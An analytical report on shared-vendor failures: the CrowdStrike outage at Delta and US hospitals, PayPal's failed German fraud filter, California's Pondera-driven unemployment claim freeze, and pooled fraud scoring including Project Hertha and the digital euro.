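At Delta Air Lines, the disruption lasted until 25 July. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated that the disruption affected at least 1.3 million passengers. American Airlines had largely recovered by the first evening, and United took about three days. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. According to Fortune (2024), Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline relied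 more on Windows than other airlines did.

Delta had to recover its crew schedules as well as its servers. The software that tracks its crews was running again by late morning on the first day, but it could not work through the backlog of changes. Pilots and flight attendants were in the wrong cities, and some reached their legal limit on working hours while they waited for the rest of a crew. Each cancelled flight then left another aircraft and crew out of place for the next day. CrowdStrike's mistake explains why Delta stopped on Friday, but it does not fully explain why Delta was still cancelling flights on Tuesday when American was not.

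### The study of 2,232 hospitals

ECU's account covers one hospital group. No public body monitors whether hospitals' computer systems are working, so there was no official count of how many hospitals the update disrupted. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the number using internet scans of hospital networks. They were already running these scans on 19 July to detect ransomware attacks.

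The study covered US hospitals that use health-record software from Epic, a large supplier. It used two kinds of scan:

- Every three hours, the researchers contacted the internet addresses belonging to each hospital and counted how many answered. They recorded a disruption if the count moved at least two standard deviations away from its level over the previous two weeks.
- Every two and a half hours, they contacted the addresses through which health-record systems exchange data with other software. They recorded a disruption if one that normally answered did not.

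Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had a detectable disruption just after the update. The first scan alone found 460 of these, the second alone found 206, and both found the other 93.

About 58% of the interruptions ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. The paper describes these as shares of services, but they are probably shares of hospitals, because the underlying counts (321 and 43) imply a total of about 553, the number of hospitals found in the first scan. The median interruption to health-record connections was about five hours.

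The researchers then tried to identify each of the 1,098 services that had stopped answering, by visiting its web address and examining the page's code:

| Type of service | Number disrupted | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Used directly in patient care | 239 | Fetal monitoring, access to scans, documents for transfers between hospitals |
| Used to run the hospital | 169 | Staff schedules, networked printers, insurance payments |
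| Used for research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant or unidentified | 631 | Donation pages, software still in testing |

Tully and colleagues acknowledge that such scans can miss things. An address that stops responding strongly suggests that the system behind it is down, but hospital staff may have had another way to use it. The scans have difficulty seeing services in the cloud or behind firewalls, so hospitals with simpler networks may be overrepresented. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients, so the study cannot establish whether a nurse missed anything because a fetal monitoring system was unreachable.

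CrowdStrike dismissed the study as junk science when it appeared. It objected that the researchers had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals or checked that the disrupted networks ran CrowdStrike's software. It also pointed to the outage in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which had begun the day before and could have caused some of the disruption.

These are fair objections to saying that the update affected any particular hospital, but they are much weaker against the overall finding. The researchers recorded 128 interruptions to health-record connections on 19 July, compared with a daily average of 6 in the two weeks before and 10.5 in the two weeks after. The update is the most likely main cause of the jump, though the Azure outage may account for part of it.

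The result of the first scan is less certain. If a hospital's count of answering addresses followed a bell curve, a single scan would find a drop of at least two standard deviations about 2% of the time by chance. Across 2,232 hospitals, that would be about 50 false detections in each round. The published results compare 19 July with ordinary days only for the health-record connections, so it is hard to know how many of the 553 hospitals were false detections.

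But the true number of US hospitals affected could well be higher than 759. ECU's health record stayed up while 60% of its devices crashed, and an outside scan might have found little wrong there. The study also left out hospitals that don't use Epic. CrowdStrike knows which hospitals are its customers and when their sensors went offline, so it could settle much of this by publishing a total without naming any of them.

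### Fast updates and staged updates

A staged rollout would have contained the damage on 19 July. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the same computers and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, it would probably have stopped in time, since it took 78 minutes to withdraw the actual release. About 85,000 machines would then have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

But waiting also has a cost, because the computers at the back of the queue remain exposed to whatever attack the update was meant to stop. Let q be the chance that an update crashes a computer, and c the cost of a crash. Let a be the chance that, during the delay, the computer suffers an attack the update would have stopped, and L the loss from that attack. If the first group reveals the fault in time, then delaying the update for the other computers is worthwhile on average when

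q × c > a × L.

In an invented example where one update in 10,000 causes a crash and each crash costs $600, the expected cost of crashes is 6 cents per computer. If an attack costs $60,000, the expected cost of delaying the update is also 6 cents when one computer in a million would be attacked during the delay. Below that rate, it is better to wait. The number of customers does not affect this comparison, so on average a large vendor faces the same choice as a small one.

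As with the hundred banks that share a fraud vendor, though, the average doesn't show how bad a simultaneous failure can be. Unlike most attacks, a bad update hits organisations at the same time. If one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to the next one, unless it uses the same vendor and crashed in the same minute. The case for staging is therefore stronger than the formula implies, and it gets stronger as more organisations in one place use the same vendor.

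Some threats do call for fast updates. The NotPetya malware crippled large companies in several countries within hours in June 2017, and a twelve-hour delay in protection against similar malware could do far more harm than it prevented. Even then, running an update on a small group of machines for an hour first would catch a fault as crude as the one in July 2024. The July rules also don't look like an emergency response. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) dates the previous update to the same file to 24 April, almost three months earlier. Unless attackers had just begun to use the technique, waiting a few more hours would probably have made little difference.

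Every hospital would prefer to receive an update after other organisations have tried it, but someone has to install it early for any faults to be found. The vendor can start with its own computers, though they will not have the same mix of old software and unusual equipment as a hospital. A large customer could help by splitting its machines into early and late groups. An airline that put half of its check-in desks in each group would protect some of them quickly and could keep boarding passengers if the update went wrong.

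### What has changed since

CrowdStrike reported a fix for each part of the failure within weeks:

| What went wrong | Change | Status in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The template listed 21 values and the sensor supplied 20 | The tool that builds the sensor checks that the numbers match | In use from 27 July |
| The sensor read past the end of the list | A bounds check | Added on 25 July, general release due by 9 August |
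| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests try a specific value in every field | Done for all existing templates |
| The validator assumed 21 values | The validator checks how many values the sensor really supplies | Due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike did not run each new rule before release | Every new rule goes through testing | Done |
| The file went to everyone at once | Staged rollout, with customer control over where and when rules arrive | In place, with finer control planned |

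The bounds check alone would have prevented this crash. The last two changes are more valuable because they would also catch faults that nobody has thought of yet. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code and commissioned a review of its process from development to release. Customers can use the new controls over updates, but they can't inspect the validator, so they have to trust CrowdStrike on most of these changes.

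In 2025 CrowdStrike described a sensor that can recognise repeated crashes and start in a safer mode, along with more options for customers to hold back new content. How much these controls help depends on whether customers use them. A large bank can afford staff to decide which computers should get new rules first, while a small clinic will probably keep the default settings, so safe defaults matter most for the organisations with the fewest staff to repair a crash.

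Since April 2025, Microsoft's partner programme has required all vendors of Windows antivirus software to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft has also added a recovery feature to Windows 11 that can download a repair when a computer repeatedly fails to start. In 2024, this might have spared many organisations from having to visit each machine.

The larger change is moving security products out of the Windows kernel. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of a Windows platform that lets them run like ordinary programs, and partners including CrowdStrike were to receive it the following month. If a sensor built this way had the same fault, Windows could close the sensor instead of crashing. The product would then fail open, leaving the computer running without the sensor's threat monitoring until it restarted.

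This move is taking years. CrowdStrike warned in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust product could do without a kernel driver entirely. Microsoft does not seem to have set a public deadline for vendors to leave the kernel, so in late 2026 it is safest for a buyer to assume that a Windows sensor still has a kernel driver unless its vendor can show otherwise. Microsoft also sells a competing product, Defender, so rival vendors have good reason to insist that Defender give up the same access they do. If every vendor ends up relying on one Microsoft platform to monitor the computer, a fault in that platform could leave all of their products unable to do so at the same time.

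### Delta's lawsuit

Delta puts its losses at about $550 million, partly offset by roughly $50 million in fuel savings. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Delta accused CrowdStrike of having "cut corners" and bypassed the testing it advertised, in a complaint quoted in ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. CrowdStrike sued Delta in federal court the same day. It blamed the slow recovery on Delta's "antiquated IT infrastructure", according to Security Management. The companies also disagree about whether CrowdStrike offered useful help. CrowdStrike says its chief executive contacted Bastian personally and got no reply, while Bastian says CrowdStrike offered only free advice.

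In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed Delta's fraud claims based on statements made before June 2022, when its current contract with CrowdStrike began. Delta kept its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim that CrowdStrike had broken a promise not to install an unauthorised "back door". KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* described the order as a heavy defeat for the airline.

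The gross negligence claim is worth far more than the claims Delta lost. The contract caps each company's liability to the other at twice the subscription fees and excludes lost revenue, but these limits do not apply to gross negligence or intentional misconduct. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any award to be in the single-digit millions. If the cap applied and Delta won $9 million, it would recover less than 2% of its claimed loss.

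Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update "on one computer", according to the ruling as quoted by Gizmodo. Judge Ellerbe has not decided whether this is true, because a judge assumes at this stage that such allegations are true. CrowdStrike's own analysis makes the claim technically plausible, since a computer with the right version of the sensor would have crashed at the next named-pipe event. It is harder to say whether skipping that test was gross negligence or an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike can point out that it ran automated checks and that four earlier releases had caused no trouble.

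The trespass claim depends on whether Delta had agreed to updates of this kind. CrowdStrike says the contract gave it permission to access and update Delta's systems. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny, and the court found this allegation enough for the claim to continue, ch-aviation reported. If Delta won on this point, security vendors might have to tell customers much more clearly which changes can reach the kernel without certification.

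The case is still in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to CrowdStrike's accounts. The US Department of Transportation also investigated Delta's treatment of passengers and closed the investigation in June 2026, as iTnews reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. In January 2026 a federal judge allowed passengers to revive some of their claims against the airline, according to Law360's *Bajra et al v. Delta Air Lines, Inc*. Passengers who sued CrowdStrike lost in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation blocked their claims.

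United's insurer refuses to cover the airline's losses from the update and argues that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

Customers could also punish a vendor by leaving, but few seem to have done so. Delta kept using CrowdStrike's products after the outage, and in August 2026 CrowdStrike raised its financial forecast for the year. Some customers may have been satisfied with the fixes, while others may have found replacing a sensor on tens of thousands of computers more trouble than staying.

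## Two failures of fraud screening: PayPal in Germany and unemployment benefits in California

A broken fraud check affects which payments go through rather than crashing computers. In August 2025, PayPal's filter for fraudulent direct debits stopped working and let fraud through, and German banks responded by blocking PayPal payments that press reports put at more than €10 billion. In December 2020, California's unemployment agency stopped paying about 1.1 million claims that a vendor's software had flagged as suspicious, and more than half of them turned out to be genuine. In both cases, much of the harm came from how organisations reacted.

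### PayPal's filter stops working

Many Germans pay for online shopping through PayPal, which then collects the money from their bank account by direct debit. In a European direct debit, the company collecting the money starts the payment, and the customer's bank pays without asking the customer each time. Customers can reverse a debit within eight weeks for any reason, or within 13 months if they never authorised it.

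The bank sees little more than the payee, the amount and a reference. PayPal also knows the shop, the login and the device, so it is much better placed to spot fraud. Its filter normally stops criminals from submitting false debits, for instance with bank details they have tricked people into revealing, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *European banks scramble after PayPal payment glitch sends billions*.

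PayPal's fraud filter failed around Friday 22 August. Invezz's *German banks block over €10B in PayPal payments amid fraud fears* (2025), drawing on the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, reports that the filter was fully or largely disabled. Banks noticed millions of suspicious debits and began blocking them on Monday 25 August, according to *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, a Reuters story in Business Recorder. They lifted the blocks two days later, according to a fraud consultant's blog, Frank on Fraud (2025).

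The €10 billion figure comes from Süddeutsche Zeitung, which did not identify its sources. A banking source told Reuters that the total was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros. The lower end seems more plausible. Five million debits averaging €60 would total €300 million, and reaching €10 billion at that average would take about 167 million debits, or two for every person in Germany. PayPal handled about $4.6 billion a day in 2024, so €10 billion would equal about two and a half days of its payments worldwide.

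The banks that halted PayPal debits reportedly included BayernLB, Helaba and DZ Bank, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*. These three provide central services to local banks. DZ Bank alone serves hundreds of cooperative banks, so just a few banks blocking payments could affect customers across much of the country.

PayPal said that a "temporary service interruption" had delayed transactions for "a small number of accounts" and that it had resolved the problem. Its account is hard to reconcile with millions of suspicious debits. The German Savings Banks Association, which represents more than 300 local banks, reported a significant effect on payments across Europe. BaFin, the German financial regulator, was told, as was the CSSF, the regulator in Luxembourg, where PayPal has its European headquarters. Germany's finance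 ministry said that BaFin was in contact with Luxembourg, according to Trade The News' *Reportedly German banks blocking PayPal payments worth in the double-digit billion range* (2025).

### One check fails open and the banks close

PayPal's filter failed open, so the banks received unchecked payments that mixed ordinary purchases with possible fraud, and they had little information to tell them apart. If the banks had paid everything, they would have had to handle refund claims later and recover the money from PayPal's side. Blocking everything would leave honest customers and shops waiting for their money.

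The Association of German Banks said its members responded in various ways, and some reportedly stopped every PayPal transaction, according to Meyer in The Register. A bank that stopped everything had in effect failed closed, although its own software was working. It had relied on PayPal's check and had no more precise one to use instead.

None of these banks had bought a fraud filter from PayPal, but they all depended on PayPal's filter because PayPal was sending them debits. A bank that listed only its own suppliers would have missed this dependence. A bank could prepare for a repeat without inspecting PayPal's software. It could set a limit on how far debits from one company may depart from their normal volume, and decide beforehand which debits to hold when they exceed it. For example, it might release small debits from customers who regularly use PayPal and hold large or first-time ones.

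PayPal has not publicly explained why the filter stopped. It uses machine learning to detect fraud, but a model's bad prediction would more likely have let through one kind of fraud than stopped all screening, so the cause was more likely an ordinary software fault or a faulty change to the system. The banks themselves decided to block payments. PayPal could have tested what happened when its filter went down, and its supervisor in Luxembourg could have asked for the results, but the German banks could not easily have done either.

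### California's fraud problem

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) pays the state's unemployment benefits. About 40,000 people normally apply each week, but an average of 500,000 a week did in the first two months of the pandemic, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. The federal government also created a temporary programme for self-employed workers, who could backdate their claims, so a first payment might be several thousand dollars. EDD had no employer payroll records to check these claims against.

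Criminals took advantage on a very large scale. EDD later estimated that $18.7 billion of the federal benefits it paid may have been fraudulent, along with $1.3 billion of regular state benefits. The Legislative Analyst considers the state figure much too high and suggests the true amount could be as low as $100 million. EDD counted workers as fraudulent if they did not confirm their identity when asked, but some had already used up their benefits and others had probably given up trying to send in documents.

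EDD's existing checks were slow and caught very little. Staff manually reviewed about 40% of applications, and a team appointed by the governor found that these reviews uncovered one fraud for every 500 claims flagged. In October 2020, on that team's advice, EDD introduced ID.me, a service that compares an applicant's photo or video with their identity documents. This helped with new applications, but millions of older claims had never gone through it.

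In December 2020, EDD hired Pondera, a fraud-detection company that Thomson Reuters had bought that March, to screen nearly 10 million claims made before it began using ID.me. EDD had started using Pondera's software in 2013 but dropped it in 2016 because it cost about $2 million a year, according to a timeline by the California Senate Republican Caucus (2024).

### How the software flagged a claim

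Pondera's software checks each claim against a set of business rules. EDD's first *Fraud Tools Assessment*, a report to the legislature, describes rules that flag claimants who share a home address, email address or internet address, who appear in death records, or whose behaviour matches a known pattern. A match raises an alert, which feeds into the claimant's risk score.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, found more detail in documents from the District of Columbia, which used the same product. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) explains that the score there ran from 0 to 100 and reflected the number and seriousness of a household's alerts. One rule raised an alert if someone travelled 25 miles or more to a big-box store, and another if they checked the balance on their benefit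 card 12 or more times in a year. Poor people with long journeys and tight budgets could easily do both. These rules concerned shopping with benefit cards, so they were probably not part of California's unemployment screen.

Thomson Reuters calls Pondera an AI analytics platform and says its algorithms look for criminal networks. EPIC writes that the company uses past benefits data to train "rule-based algorithms". Some of the system may therefore learn from data, but EDD's account of how the system produced alerts is mainly about rules. EDD also wrote that it had defined much of the custom work itself, with technical guidance from Thomson Reuters. The California flags probably came from rules written by both Thomson Reuters and EDD, with AI in a smaller role.

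### EDD stops the payments

The software flagged 3.5 million claims. EDD had already disqualified about 1.9 million of them, and on 26 December 2020 it stopped payment on another 1.4 million, according to *Local, State and Federal Law Enforcement Collaborate to Protect Californians* (2021), a statement from Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. EDD then sent 1.1 million of those claimants to ID.me, which is the figure usually cited. It sent paper requests for proof of identity to about 100,000 others, and it questioned the eligibility of the remaining 200,000 or disqualified them, according to Lake County News' *Employment Development Department said it completes work on old backlogged claims*.

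EDD decided to stop paying, though it was under pressure to act. California's district attorneys had recommended Pondera, and a state group that included prosecutors and the FBI was coordinating the response to fraud. A month later the legislature still didn't know which criteria EDD had used or who had approved the suspensions. *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2021) suggested that lawmakers ask about both.

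Claimants learned about the suspensions from a tweet that did not explain how to get their money back, according to CBS News' *EDD Suspends 'High Risk' Accounts To Weed Out Fraud*. EDD began sending instructions on 6 January. In a letter to a legislator published by the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021), EDD's director said it usually released a claim two or three days after the claimant verified their identity, or seven to ten days if a name or date of birth didn't match. Even someone who answered the first email immediately would therefore have gone about two weeks without payment. Genuine claimants waited several weeks for their payments to be restored, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California’s Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022).

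By 16 February, 415,848 people had proved their identity, while 450,543 had not opened the email. The total who proved genuine eventually reached 600,000.

Bank of America, which issued the state's benefit cards, had also frozen about 350,000 cards over suspected fraud. By February 2021, only about 16,000 of those cardholders, or 5%, had confirmed their identity with EDD. The bank's list may have contained far more fraud than Pondera's, or its cardholders may have had more trouble confirming their identity.

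Elaine Howle, who examined EDD's handling of fraud as state auditor, compared it to a pendulum in an interview with CalMatters (2023). She said EDD first "opened up the door" to fraud, then froze accounts when it realised what was happening.

### What the California numbers imply

At least 600,000 of the 1.1 million flagged claims were genuine, or 55%. The true share could be much higher, because the other 500,000 include people who never opened an email or gave up. In February 2021, EDD classed only 67,000 of the 1.1 million as known or suspected fraud, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. The result depends on how many of the unconfirmed claims were fraudulent:

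| Assumption about the 500,000 unconfirmed claims | Genuine share of all flags | Frauds found per 500 flags |
|---|---|---|
| All were fraudulent | 55% | 227 |
| Half were fraudulent | 77% | 114 |
| Only 67,000 were fraudulent | 94% | 30 |

Even in the bottom row, the software's flags were right much more often than those of EDD's staff, who found one fraud per 500 flags. But the software's flags stopped more than a million claims at once, while manual review delayed them one at a time.

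A fairly low rate of false alarms can still produce more false alarms than frauds, because most claimants are honest. Let b be the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Let s be the share of frauds that the software flags, and f the share of genuine claims that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are fraud = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

In January 2021 EDD estimated that between 10% and 27% of the benefits it had paid were fraudulent. If 10% of the 10 million claims were fraudulent, there were 1 million fraudulent claims and 9 million genuine ones. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent, the software flagged 50% of the fraudulent claims (s). The 600,000 false alarms were about 6.7% of the genuine claims (f). The software would therefore have left about 93% of genuine claims unflagged, but only 45% of the claims it flagged would have been fraudulent.

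EPIC describes this result as an accuracy rate of 46%, but it means that at most 46% of the 1.1 million flags were correct. The share of all 10 million claims that the software judged correctly would be much higher. The calculation may also be unfair to Pondera because it excludes 1.9 million other flagged claims that EDD had already disqualified, many of which may have been obvious frauds.

The same software would do far worse in normal times. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that fraud usually makes up less than 1% of claims in the regular state programme. If b were 1% and s and f were unchanged, only about 7% of flagged claims would be fraudulent. In 2022 the office recommended that the legislature reject Pondera's contracts, partly because most of the fraud had been in federal programmes that had since ended.

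### Where to set the threshold

Judging by California's numbers, EDD seems to have set the threshold too low for an action as severe as stopping payment without notice. The 55% is an average, and if the risk score worked at all, claims just above the threshold were less likely to be fraudulent than those with the highest scores. The freeze was therefore hardest to justify for people whose claims barely crossed the threshold.

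EDD could have used two thresholds, stopping the highest-scoring claims immediately and giving everyone else time to prove their identity. The Legislative Analyst suggested 30 days' notice before stopping payments. At the regular programme's average benefit of about $330 a week, paying 500,000 fraudulent claims for another 30 days would have cost about $700 million. Withholding four weeks' benefits from 600,000 genuine claimants kept about $800 million from them. Both figures are probably too high, because many of the claims were no longer drawing benefits. EDD's director said the department could not work out how much had gone unpaid.

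The state would probably never recover most of the $700 million, while most genuine claimants would eventually get their money. But unemployed people often cannot wait a month to pay their rent. The better policy seems to be giving the middle group notice and stopping payments immediately in the worst cases, though EDD would have needed to know how reliable the scores were.

A small trial could have shown EDD that at least half the flags were wrong before it stopped 1.1 million people's payments. If EDD had asked a random 1,000 of the flagged claimants to verify their identity while it kept paying them, about 545 would eventually have done so, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Waiting a few weeks for the replies would have cost something.

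In February 2021, the California State Auditor (2021) reported that EDD did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked. EDD did not start gathering information to evaluate the software until March, almost three months after the freeze.

### The same product in other states

Thomson Reuters sells to many agencies besides EDD. It said in April 2021 that the product combining Pondera with its own database was analysing more than 30% of all US unemployment claims. According to EPIC's complaint, agencies in at least 42 states received the system. But EPIC's announcement of the complaint says only that the company had "offered" it to agencies in those states, so the 42 may include states that never used it.

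Other agencies might not have California's error rate, because they use different rules and act on flags differently. Iowa used Pondera to pursue people it believed it had overpaid, including some who had committed no fraud. But many customers rely on CLEAR, Thomson Reuters' database of billions of public and commercial records. An outdated address or a false death record in CLEAR could produce false alarms in several states, even if each state had written its own rules.

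Some agencies could not check the product properly even when they wanted to. The District of Columbia told EPIC that it had no documents on accuracy testing. Two years after the freeze, California's Employment Development Department was still trying to obtain some of Thomson Reuters' proprietary information, and in its February 2025 assessment it was still looking for gaps in what the vendor had provided about its algorithms and rules. It is reasonable to keep the rules from the public, since a criminal who knew them could get around them, but that is a much weaker reason to keep them from the agency that acts on them.

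EPIC filed its complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2024, accusing Thomson Reuters of unfair and deceptive practices and asking the FTC to investigate and have the system destroyed. Thomson Reuters does not appear to have published a direct reply, and the FTC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint. Before the complaint, Thomson Reuters (2021) had said that agencies receive guidance about risk and take "whatever action they deem necessary and appropriate".

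That is a fair description of what happened in California, where EDD chose both the suspension and the lack of notice, but it is a weaker defence of the product. EPIC points out that Thomson Reuters' website marketed the software for screening benefit applicants while stating that customers may not use it to establish eligibility for government benefits. An agency that followed the disclaimer strictly could use a flag to start an investigation but would need other evidence to refuse a claim.

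### What California did next

EDD kept the software. In January 2022 it worked with Thomson Reuters to recalibrate the rules so that they would catch fewer honest people. EDD's assessments count how many fraudulent claims the software stopped:

| Period | Claims EDD counts as prevented fraud | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 703,378 | $6.1 billion |
| 2021 | 247,220 | $4.4 billion |
| 2022 | 50,725 | $126 million |
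| January to September 2024 | 5,526 | $19 million |

Most of the 703,378 claims in the 2020 figure probably came from the freeze, because EDD introduced the software only in December of that year. Of the 1.4 million claims that EDD stopped, 600,000 were confirmed and about 800,000 were not. EDD therefore seems to have counted most people who never confirmed their claims as fraudsters, the practice that the Legislative Analyst had criticised. The February 2025 assessment does not report how many genuine claimants the software flagged, so the effect of the recalibration is unclear.

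States have a new reason to set low thresholds. In June 2026, the US Labor Department threatened to withhold administrative funds from states that failed to crack down on unemployment fraud (Purifoy 2026, *Punching In*). A state can show that it is complying by counting the claims it has stopped, and false alarms raise that count unless someone checks them.

California's safeguard for people the software wrongly flags has been a separate identity check. EDD chose Socure to replace ID.me from 2025. In May 2026 Thomson Reuters and Socure announced a partnership to combine CLEAR's identity data with Socure's verification platform, according to Biometric Update's *Thomson Reuters and Socure partner on AI-driven fraud prevention*. It is not clear whether California's checks will use the combined data. If they do, a mistake in CLEAR could cause the software to flag an honest claimant and the identity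 check to reject the same person.

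## Pooled fraud scoring: card networks and the digital euro

Banks have a good reason to share a fraud-scoring vendor, because a model that covers many banks can catch fraud that looks harmless at each of them. Visa, Mastercard and the US analytics company FICO already sell scores from such models. The European Central Bank (ECB) plans to build a similar score into the digital euro, a proposed electronic form of cash.

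### A pattern spread over a hundred banks

Suppose a criminal has card numbers stolen from customers of 100 banks and tests them with small purchases at one online shop. Each bank's customers normally make about 100 purchases a day there, and the criminal adds 20 per bank. If people shop independently, the daily count at one bank has a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of 100, so the extra purchases put the count about two standard deviations above normal. A bank would see a jump that large by chance about one day in 40, so it would have little reason to investigate.

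A card network can count the purchases at all 100 banks together. It expects 10,000 a day, with a standard deviation of 100, and the criminal adds 2,000. That is 20 standard deviations above normal. With n banks, the extra purchases grow in proportion to n but the random variation grows only with its square root, so

signal across n banks = √n × signal at one bank.

These invented numbers overstate the network's advantage, because a sale or a holiday raises purchases at every bank on the same day. Even if such days made the total vary by 5%, the extra purchases would still put it about four standard deviations above normal.

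Pooling also gives a model more examples to learn from. If 0.08% of payments were fraudulent, as at the European retail bank described earlier, a small bank with 10,000 card payments a day would have only about eight frauds a day, spread over many methods. A vendor can also use what it learns at one bank to protect the others. By the company's own account, given by its chief risk officer in *Security at network scale* (Fabara, 2026), Visa can detect a threat in one region and deploy protection worldwide, often within hours.

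### How much the shared models cover

Most of the public figures come from the vendors. The main exception is *Mastercard boosts fraud fighting with GenAI*, in the card-industry trade publication Nilson Report, but it probably relies on Mastercard's data too. A VentureBeat (2026) article based on an interview with a Mastercard executive gives a higher figure for Mastercard's whole network, with peaks of 70,000 payments a second.

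| Service | Coverage | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Advanced Authorization | Every payment on Visa's network, more than 127 billion a year by 2019 | Visa, its own figure |
| Mastercard Decision Intelligence | 143 billion payments in 2023 | Nilson Report |
| Mastercard's whole network | About 160 billion payments a year | VentureBeat |
| FICO Falcon | More than 10,000 institutions and 180 billion payments a year | FICO, its own figure |
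| FICO's products together | 4 billion payment cards | FICO, its own figure |

Unlike the companies behind the other two systems, FICO does not run a card network. It trains Falcon's models on payment data from a consortium of institutions and sells the software to banks. According to FICO's *The Future of Fraud Protection*, Falcon has used neural networks since 1992, so pooled machine learning is much older than generative AI.

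The rows overlap, since a Visa payment by a customer of a Falcon bank can count in both. They also measure coverage, not how much a bank depends on a score. A bank may receive Visa's score for every payment and give it little weight, or it may have no other fraud model.

The vendors' performance claims are harder to use. Mastercard said in 2024 that a new version of its service would improve fraud detection by 20% on average and cut false alarms by more than 85%, according to TechInformed's *Mastercard builds a payments AI model*. Visa (2026) credits its score for transfers between bank accounts with catching over 50% more fraud and helping to cut unnecessary alerts by over 40%. Without a baseline, a 20% improvement could mean catching 60% of fraud instead of 50%, or 24% instead of 20%. The figures also don't separate the benefit of pooled data from that of a newer algorithm.

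### Project Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub, part of an international bank owned by central banks, separated the two in an experiment with the Bank of England called Project Hertha. The project's report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, compares banks working alone to detect money laundering with banks that also received risk scores from the payment system connecting them. Criminals often launder money by passing it through accounts at several banks. Each bank sees money enter and leave its own customer's account, while the payment system can follow the money from bank to bank.

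No real customers took part. The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers trained generative AI models on anonymised bank data and used them to simulate a year of payments. The result was 308 million transactions by 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks.
2. They added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. About 1% of accounts were involved.
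3. They gave each bank full data on its own customers. The payment system had data from every bank, but only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts.
4. They trained the same kind of model for both on seven types of scheme over the first nine months, then tested the models on the last three months. They left the other three types out of the training to represent new crimes.
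5. Each method flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so none could find more crime simply by raising more alerts.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The BIS Innovation Hub reports that the payment system's scores helped detect 12% more illicit accounts overall, a rise of about five percentage points. The gain was 26% for new types of scheme. It was largest for schemes that involved many accounts across different banks, and the scores doubled detection accuracy for some of these.

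False alarms also fell slightly. Because about 1% of accounts were illicit and each method flagged 1%, the share of flags that were correct was about the same as the share of illicit accounts found. So about 560 of every 1,000 flagged accounts were innocent when the banks worked alone, compared with about 510 when they used the system's scores. The threshold for flagging accounts made a bigger difference. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% were false alarms, but this rose to 73% when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones.

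Banks benefited from the payment system's scores only if they kept their own models. When they relied on those scores alone, average precision, a measure of accuracy across all thresholds, was about 10% lower than with their own monitoring. The best method was to feed the system's score into the bank's model, which learned from past investigations when to rely on it. A real bank might lose less accuracy by relying on Visa's score alone, because Visa has more data on each payment than Hertha's payment system did.

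The pooled model also depended on the banks' investigations. A version that looked for unusual accounts without learning from confirmed cases found only 6% of the illicit accounts, compared with 39% for the trained version. If banks stopped investigating anything the shared score rated as safe, they would stop supplying the cases that could correct it.

The direction of Hertha's result is more trustworthy than its size. The researchers chose which laundering schemes to include, which partly determined how much a view across banks could add. They also simulated no business accounts, and card fraud may behave differently from laundering. Still, Hertha made a fairer comparison than Aurora, an earlier BIS project that reported a threefold improvement in detection. Aurora compared pooled analysis with fixed rules at individual banks, so some of its gain probably came from replacing the rules.

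### A central fraud score for the digital euro

Under the ECB's plan, banks and other payment providers would offer digital euro wallets to the public, and the ECB and the national central banks would run the central system that settles payments. In October 2025, the ECB chose suppliers for five parts of this system (ECB, 2025). For fraud detection, it ranked Feedzai, a Portuguese company, first and the German arm of the consultancy Capgemini second.

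According to American Banker's *Europe's central bank taps Feedzai for digital euro fraud shield*, a bank would send details of an online payment to the central service, where Feedzai's model would calculate a risk score and return it in real time. The bank would have to consider the score alongside its own controls before deciding whether to approve the payment. Feedzai would also analyse settled payments across all providers to find frauds that got through, and send the providers fraud statistics.

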